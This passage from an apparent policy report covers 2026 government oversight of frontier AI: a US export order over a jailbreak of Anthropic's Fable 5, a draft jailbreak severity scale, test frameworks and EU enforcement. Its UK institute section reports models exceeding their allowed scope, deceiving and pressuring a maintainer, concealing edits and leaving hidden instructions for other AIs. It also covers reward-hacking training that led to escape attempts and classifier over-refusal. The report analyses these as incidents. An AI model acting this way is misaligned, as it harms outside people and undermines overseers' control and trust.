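Evidence from Britain gives this worry some support. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing Anthropic's account of the model, reports that the British institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model used tools. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and CNAS did not say how many harmful tasks the British method unlocked. Still, the result suggests that skilled attackers might get further than Amazon did. Anthropic had this result before launch, so it cannot by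 itself explain the sudden urgency on 12 June.

Critics suspected that politics had influenced the order. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its supply chain earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives for the order. The White House said the order was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute.

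### CAISI's part

Before the release, Anthropic worked with "the US government", the British institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The company did not name the American agency in its June statement. The agency was most likely CAISI, because it had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but CAISI's role before the release is unconfirmed.

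CAISI's influence on the order is harder to establish. Axios' and Fortune's accounts of the calls on 11 and 12 June do not mention CAISI. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came closest to an official explanation at a House hearing in July that S&P Global (2026) covered. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of Commerce handled assessments, and named CAISI.

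This answer describes how responsibilities are divided, but it does not establish that CAISI checked Amazon's report or advised Lutnick to act. Less than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the demand to Anthropic. In that time, CAISI could have repeated one attack or used earlier results, but it could not have completed a full new evaluation. Kessler also said that the other departments that normally review export licences had not needed to approve the letter.

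CAISI's work after the order is clearer. Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Cybersecurity Dive also attributed this judgement to Anthropic. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed Commerce had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He did not describe any test results.

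CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI, days after the June executive order, to stop publishing its evaluations. But CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so any such instruction was temporary or limited.

CAISI's own view would be valuable because Anthropic's summary included the old safeguards. If CAISI did consider them extraordinarily strong, the department's own testers thought highly of the protection that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. Both positions could be defensible, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for an exceptionally dangerous model. But without its report, outsiders can't tell how CAISI reconciled the two, or whether it disagreed with the order.

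### Clearance, repair and return, 13 June to 1 July

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. The first round of talks ended on Tuesday without a settlement. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

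On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted his conclusion that appropriate safeguards were in place against "diversion risks". He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

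Officials had thus cleared the model with fewer safeguards first. This makes sense if they trusted checks on users more than checks on requests. A vetted electricity company is unlikely to attack a power grid, even if the model would help it do so, whereas Fable 5's safeguards had to work against anyone with an account.

Lutnick lifted the order on both models on 30 June. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that exports and deemed exports of either model no longer required a licence. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide from 1 July. Mythos 5 returned to a set of American organisations, and the company continued to consult the government about giving it to other partners, including some abroad.

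Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%, which is more precise than Anthropic's claim. The result covers one technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

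The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Even before the order, security workers had joked that the model would not help with basic defensive tasks. After its return, some users complained that it blocked coding requests and simple biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised to make the classifier more accurate.

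The new classifier probably brought little benefit. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. An attacker using Amazon's technique would lose little by being sent to the weaker model. The classifier would matter more if the technique could also have unlocked Mythos's unusual abilities, a possibility that Anthropic's published tests did not rule out.

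The order did make Anthropic change its product. In 2025, developers had mostly fixed flaws that they also considered worth fixing. This time, Anthropic spent two weeks fixing a flaw it considered minor and accepted a worse service for legitimate users, while its two most advanced models earned little or nothing. The case is good evidence that a binding order can make a reluctant developer act, but much weaker evidence that the change made anyone safer.

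### Anthropic's four commitments

Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. The company announced four commitments on 30 June, some of which extended its existing cooperation:

1. Give designated government partners earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers.
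2. Investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently.
3. Set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for its tests.
4. Work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The second commitment could fill a gap seen in the 2025 cases, where companies often reported a fix without an independent retest. The first is less definite because Anthropic did not specify how long testers would have a model or who would decide whether it was advanced enough to qualify. Anthropic also did not promise to delay a release if officials found a serious problem. The company said these arrangements should eventually become regulation for all frontier developers.

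### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding was serious, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

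An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- *Breadth* measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

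The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. That level can go up if the rubric underestimates the danger, for example when developers have no quick way to fix the flaw, but it cannot go down. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrated this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before that would have scored highly, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

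The Amazon case can be scored in two ways. The ratings below are rough estimates based on public accounts, and neither side has published an official score.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's evidence | On officials' claims |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models matched the reported results | High: access to Mythos-level hacking |
| Breadth | Low: finding known flaws and testing repairs | High: the full range of hacking abilities |
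| Ease of weaponization | Low: several manual steps | Uncertain: no working attack made public |
| Discoverability | Medium: found within days, but not published | Medium to high: six companies reportedly found a workaround |
| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 |

On the published evidence, CJS-0 is the better-supported result. But the example shows a weakness in the scale: the result depends almost entirely on the first score, and assessors can disagree about whether that score should reflect only what the researchers obtained or also what the technique could obtain from harder code. The draft did not name an independent body to settle such disagreements. Anthropic also published the zero rule after a dispute in which it had argued that other models could do the same thing, so the rule favours its side. The rule is still sensible, because blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere achieves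 little.

CNAS had proposed a similar scale on 26 June, but wanted the government to make the assessment. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and then judge their severity. One of the four criteria was *depth*, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or also for long tasks that a model carries out by itself. This criterion would have distinguished the British attack from Amazon's more clearly than Anthropic's criteria do. Officials could then match their response to the danger, from a patch to a complete shutdown.

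### The order compared with NSM-25

The table compares the warning procedure in NSM-25, which had ended on 5 June, with what happened a week later.

| Step | NSM-25, paragraph (e)(iv) | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concern | Any evidence available to the institute or another agency | Amazon's report, after calls to senior officials |
| Official judgement | Capabilities could be used to harm public safety significantly | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
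| Who contacts the developer | Primarily the US institute | White House and other senior officials, then the Commerce Secretary |
| What the developer receives | Findings and any recommended fixes | A demand to act within 90 minutes, then a letter without technical details |
| Freedom to refuse | Complete | None, under threat of penalties |
| Retest | No requirement | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards |

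NSM-25 would not have prevented the order, because it did not change Commerce's export powers. But under NSM-25's procedure, the institute might have given Anthropic a technical explanation before the threat of penalties.

The two procedures also treated safeguards differently. NSM-25 concerned a model's capabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so a determination about one would have covered the other, and Amazon's jailbreak would not have been needed to justify it. The June dispute was about whether the safeguards made that model safe enough for the public, a question NSM-25 left to the recommendations.

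### Export control as a means of enforcement

Commerce did not need a new law to act against Fable 5, and its letter worked within five hours. That speed could be valuable if a model were already helping attackers, but export controls are a clumsy way to make a model safer. They restrict foreigners, although an American criminal may be just as dangerous. A company that can check nationality could also comply without fixing the flaw. The June letter set no technical standard for Anthropic to meet to have the restrictions lifted.

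Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, called the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The think tank R Street Institute argued that the administration had imposed the same compulsory approval that Executive Order 14409 had explicitly ruled out. The executive order stated only that the relevant section did not itself authorise such approval, and Lutnick relied on a different law, though the practical effect on a developer might be the same.

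Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, expected the unpredictability to make developers more secretive. Ma reports that he thought they might keep more models in-house and be less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with officials. This is a serious risk for CAISI, because companies have a reason to report less if a reported flaw can lead to a shutdown within a day.

The same threat may also keep companies working with the government. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary process. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

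## July to December 2026: unpublished US test rules and the question of who tests first

In July, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that companies should follow the path set out in the June executive order, but officials were still writing the rules for it. CAISI, which held the government's testing agreements with five developers, lost its director the same month.

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director after three months, a Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios on 20 July. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency NIST, became acting director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the outset, and that Commerce expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. AP reported on 8 November that the post was still vacant, with the head of NIST filling in.

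CAISI's freedom to publish was also in doubt. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the centre would probably keep evaluating models for the government but might not be able to share its findings with the public. According to AP, members of Congress were asking by August why its reports on certain systems had suddenly stopped. However, CAISI still published assessments of Chinese models in July and again by October.

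### The framework of 3 August

Executive Order 14409 had called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, and on 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework. It did not release the document, the measurements officials would use or the date when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

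The little that is public comes from officials' remarks and from people who attended briefings. The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks before it is released more widely. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official told reporters the framework was ready by its deadline and talks on the next steps had begun. CAISI has some part in the framework, though the June order did not mention the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story of 12 October, mentions this role but does not describe it.

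At a briefing the day after the announcement, officials told a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, that the framework would stay private. They also said they would hold a public event later in August to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies not at the briefing had to decide whether to volunteer for a procedure they could not read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relayed critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

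Suppose a small company without contacts in Washington had built Heron, the invented model that broke into simulated hospital networks. The company would know from the June order that it could ask whether Heron qualified as a covered frontier model, but it would not know how officials run the tests, what they expect it to hand over, or how they treat a model that fails. A larger competitor that attended the briefing could learn these details and plan its launch around them.

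Keeping the test questions secret stops companies from training their models on them. Officials could still publish how to apply, how long each stage takes and who tells the developer the result, because none of this would disclose the questions.

CBS News reported in September that the framework was still hidden. It remained unpublished in mid-October and appears not to have come out since.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check the claim that the arrangement is voluntary. Under the June order, the developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get a covered model early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the government had begun to dictate these choices and that official approval was now needed for Anthropic's partner list for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak,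 a similar programme. The White House said participation was voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. If the sources are right, officials can now influence who a model's first customers are without relying on any finding about its safeguards.

### 122 runs at the British institute

While the White House was finishing its framework, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally found a serious risk during one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes an exercise comparing two cyber ranges, or simulated computer networks. Staff ran seven models on the ranges a total of 122 times. Each model had to break into connected parts of the range and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

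The institute gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the classifiers that developers use to block hacking. It considered both choices normal for such tests. The public could not use the models in this form.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. They stopped all related runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then searched the records of every run.

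| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems. The investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI admitted that in several cases an alert person had only narrowly prevented it.

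The runs influenced one another, so the data cannot show that Mythos 5 misbehaves in about a fifth of such tests, as the table might suggest. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The results are much stronger evidence that the behaviour is possible than of how often it occurs.

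It is also uncertain how far the institute's own setup caused the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but included no rule to leave outsiders alone. However, some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

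This finding was unusual for the institutes, which had earlier tested what a malicious person could get a model to do. In this case nobody had asked for an attack on outsiders, and the flaw was partly in the model and partly in the testing. Patching a classifier would not have helped, because the institute had turned the classifiers off.

### What the developers heard and changed

The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after discovering the incident and one day before publishing. The notice gave OpenAI enough detail to describe both actions by its model, the limits the testers had intended and the missing instruction about internet use (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had used outside accounts and services it did not need for the task, including a login credential that another company's agent had left exposed. One of its setups could have delivered attack code to outside systems, but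 it did not work.

OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies risky tests, when it agrees to internet access or weaker safeguards, and how testers should report an incident. OpenAI also promised to bring national institutes, private evaluators and other developers together to agree on common practices. It did not announce a change to GPT-5.6 Sol in response to the British finding.

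OpenAI had a second reason for the review. On 29 July the security firm Irregular had told OpenAI about a test that should have been sealed off from the internet but was left connected by a configuration error. During the test, a model attacked a real website that had the same address as the fictional target. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access from a misconfigured outside test, and Meta disclosed a breach in the first week of August. Nolan noted that Meta was the third major developer to do so. The problem was therefore not limited to one government institute's procedures.

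Anthropic went further. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and had resumed them only under new conditions. Every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking now has to:

- run the tests in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access unless Anthropic and the tester have agreed on a way to stop a run that goes out of bounds;
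- have the model try to break out of that environment first, under close supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- state in the instructions which targets and actions are allowed;
- watch each run as it happens and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

The British institute announced much the same measures. It is adding live monitoring, finer controls on network access, and checks that tasks are solvable, and it is auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Both the institute and Anthropic planned independent reviews by METR.

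These precautions are sensible, but they shift some control from the tester to the developer. In 2025 the companies gave the institutes access and the institutes decided how to attack. Under Anthropic's conditions, a tester that wants realistic internet access must first agree with the company on how to contain the model. A company could use such conditions to delay an unwelcome test, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has done so.

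Anthropic suspected that flawed training had contributed to the models' behavior. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and some tasks had let models collect the reward by cheating. To study the effect, researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations based partly on the British incident, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's publicly available models, behaved less badly.

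The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but weaker evidence about what caused the July incident. Mythos 5, which was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, was not publicly available and may not have been part of the comparison. Anthropic did not claim that flawed training was the sole cause. It built a classifier to detect escape attempts and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, with some still on hold at the end of August.

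Developers' warnings to governments can also come late. OpenAI reportedly gave Australia late notice of an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The operator of a public service needs to know quickly so it can check its records and close any gap, but the developer may want to finish its own investigation first. OpenAI promised clearer rules on incident notification in its August review, but those rules are for outside tests of its models, where OpenAI receives the notice.

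### The evaluation of GPT-6 Astra

The British institute tested for the same danger in OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, this time in a full simulation. It used a pre-release version, again with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

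In its system card, by contrast, OpenAI described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The company had simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its internal work and counted how often a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's commentary, gives the totals as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra was less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions while browsing or doing office work.

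Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI measured behaviour in ordinary work, where a model seldom has a reason to attack anyone, while the British institute tested models in a situation that rewards persistent hacking. The British figure also counts completed attacks, so Astra could have scored higher than Sol by succeeding more often, even if both had tried equally often. Without the number of attempts, a reader cannot tell how much of the more than fourfold difference reflects a greater willingness to attack.

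Socket concluded that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI had tested, but this did not establish that it would respect limits everywhere. Socket noted that Astra looked for login credentials more often than Sol, despite receiving fewer flags overall. OpenAI acknowledged another limitation of testing, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

The institute published its results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. A buyer who chose Astra in its first weeks could read OpenAI's favourable comparison but not the British one. It is unclear whether OpenAI received the results before the launch or changed anything because of them.

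### American agencies first

The British institute had at least received Astra before its release. In September the US government reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the institute saw them. The institute could still receive models before release under this arrangement, but if American officials used the full 30 days in the June order and the launch date stayed fixed, it might have little or no time to evaluate them.

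The United States has a case for testing first. Both companies have their headquarters there, and the Seoul commitments of 2024 gave a developer's home government a special role. American agencies may also want to learn what a model can do before testers in another country work with a version that has its safeguards removed. But the two governments have tested models in parallel since 2024, so technical reasons alone do not require one to wait for the other.

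The clearest change in British access was Anthropic's decision not to give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the British government. According to eWeek, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither side said the relationship was over, and neither said whether the institute would get the model later.

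Anthropic's decision has several possible explanations. One is the US request, though public evidence does not connect the two. Another is the July incident, in which an earlier Mythos model attacked real targets from the institute's computers. Anthropic may have wanted its new conditions for outside testers in place first, though it had resumed outside hacking tests by the end of August. A third is that Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, but eWeek noted that the company had restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way and still let the British institute test it.

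The missing test mattered because Anthropic claimed to have reduced the problem the institute had found, and the institute was well placed to check that claim but did not have the model before launch. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict how often this would happen in practice.

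An American agency might have made that check instead, but if it did, it has not published the result. The public therefore loses more from a US-first rule than the two governments do, because the governments can share findings privately and the British institute has recently been much more willing than CAISI to publish what it learns about American models. The effect on models after Mythos 5.1 is not yet clear.

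### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump responded to the summer's incidents by relying on the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the signatories agreed to assess their models' risks, examine the models' abilities and behaviour internally, and accept outside reviews. The accord emphasises cyberattacks.

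The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. Meta signed the accord but was not one of the five developers with a CAISI testing agreement, while Microsoft, which has an agreement, did not sign.

Press accounts of the accord do not describe a larger role for CAISI, although the promise of outside reviews could have given it one. A company could presumably keep that promise by hiring a private firm, which would answer to the company and might lack a government tester's access to secret information.

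On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who will coordinate the government's approach to AI and its dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

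None of the group's four members comes from the Commerce Department, so neither CAISI nor NIST has a representative. Trump gave the group no published powers over models and no role in enforcing the accord. He wrote in September that the government would look for wrongdoing through the existing criminal and civil justice system, which mostly acts after someone has caused harm. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether the new role would include "developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models".

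Clayton's remarks suggest that he is interested in some kind of rules but has little interest in delay. He told the Wall Street Journal that the group would examine existing law and what Congress could do, and cited finance, where regulators and the industry had worked out risk models together. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that in an earlier CNBC interview he called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development because other countries would continue.

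### CAISI's move towards the White House

The accord, the Force and the new name, CAISSI, did not change CAISI's formal role, and the centre remained the industry's main contact in government. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that Trump's September order on terminology did not require changes to existing contracts.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told the site that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. According to CNA, a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

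In November AP cited two former officials who said the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to the Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

The move could make the centre's findings more influential. Under the June order, the NSA director must consult the national cyber director and the president's science adviser before setting the threshold for covered frontier models. CAISSI's experts would therefore work for people with a say in that decision. Supporters also told AP that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money.

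Critics feared that political staff could soften or suppress a finding to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in charge. No public evidence shows that the White House has altered a result, but with publication halted, outsiders would struggle to notice if it did.

This also matters to developers in practice, because they signed their agreements with a centre inside a standards agency, and some of its senior staff may now answer to the officials who help decide how the government treats a model. After the Fable 5 order, a company might hesitate to discuss an unfixed flaw with them, or it might equally prefer to talk directly to people who can settle the matter. The administration has not explained whose view prevails if NIST and the White House disagree about a finding,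 or which of them would tell the developer.

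## August to December 2026: regulators with binding powers and proposals to give institutes a legal basis

The European Union's AI Act sets out who can judge a model dangerous and what its developer must then do. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office on 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must assess and reduce this risk, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

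### From a request for information to a fine

The AI Office can look into a model without an invitation from its developer. Under European Commission guidance, developers must notify the office when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes how engineers, contractors and other insiders can report a problem anonymously, and how companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. A Scientific Panel can also send the office a formal alert. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

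Suppose Heron, the invented model that broke into simulated hospital networks, is on sale in the EU, and one of its engineers reports that the company ignored the test result. The AI Office would probably begin by asking the company for information. *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets it demand the developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

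If the answers are insufficient, the office can run its own evaluation of Heron. It can also run one to investigate a systemic risk, even if the answers are sufficient. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to consult a board of national representatives first, and allows it to appoint outside experts for the tests.

The European Commission can seek much deeper access to models than the institutes have negotiated. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can request access to a model's weights and source code, and to the computers that host it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal the tests. British officials asked for weights in 2023 without success.

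The same rules are meant to keep the outside experts independent. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any shared ownership or staff and any contracts with developers in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can also object to an expert. These rules could exclude some of the most experienced private evaluators, since developers are their main customers.

The next power is the one the institutes lack. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask Heron's developer to:

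- comply with its general duties, such as keeping technical documents;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined, so in practice they work as orders. The Commission can require a fix only after an evaluation raises a concern. That concern is a kind of determination, and the Act's wording for it is about as vague as that of NSM-25. The Act sets no such condition for withdrawal, only a general test that the measure is "necessary and appropriate".

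Heron's developer could avoid an order by committing to its own fix during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. By contrast, no one could enforce the four promises Anthropic made after the Fable 5 order.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before the evaluation is finished. Its implementing rules require an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that suggests, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. The measure would therefore not cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

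The last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists grounds that include refusing access to a model and failing to carry out a measure.

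Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the complete versions. If the Commission fines the company, the company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. NSM-25 gave developers none of these rights, but they could decline the advice.

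### What the AI Office had done by December

The office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dated them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dated them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

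One set of requests went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered safety, including model security, tests by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq notes that companies can ignore a simple request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model, but that model developers must answer one under Article 91.

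The summer's break-ins soon became the main subject. OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies first supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

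The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that it had sent them the previous Friday. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response to the incidents.

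On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. In its first four months of enforcement, the office had publicly reached only the first step of the procedure and had announced no model evaluations, required fixes or fines.

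Whether it can go further in these cases is legally disputed. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers tests before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is likely to be the Commission's answer.

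If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have strong powers over models on the market but weak ones before release, when the institutes do much of their work. It could order a recall of Heron but might have no power over a careless test of Heron's successor. This matters because the organisations attacked in July were broken into during model testing.

The Commission also has a political reason for caution. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act. A Commission official told her that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, urged the office to use its powers early, saying the first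 three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

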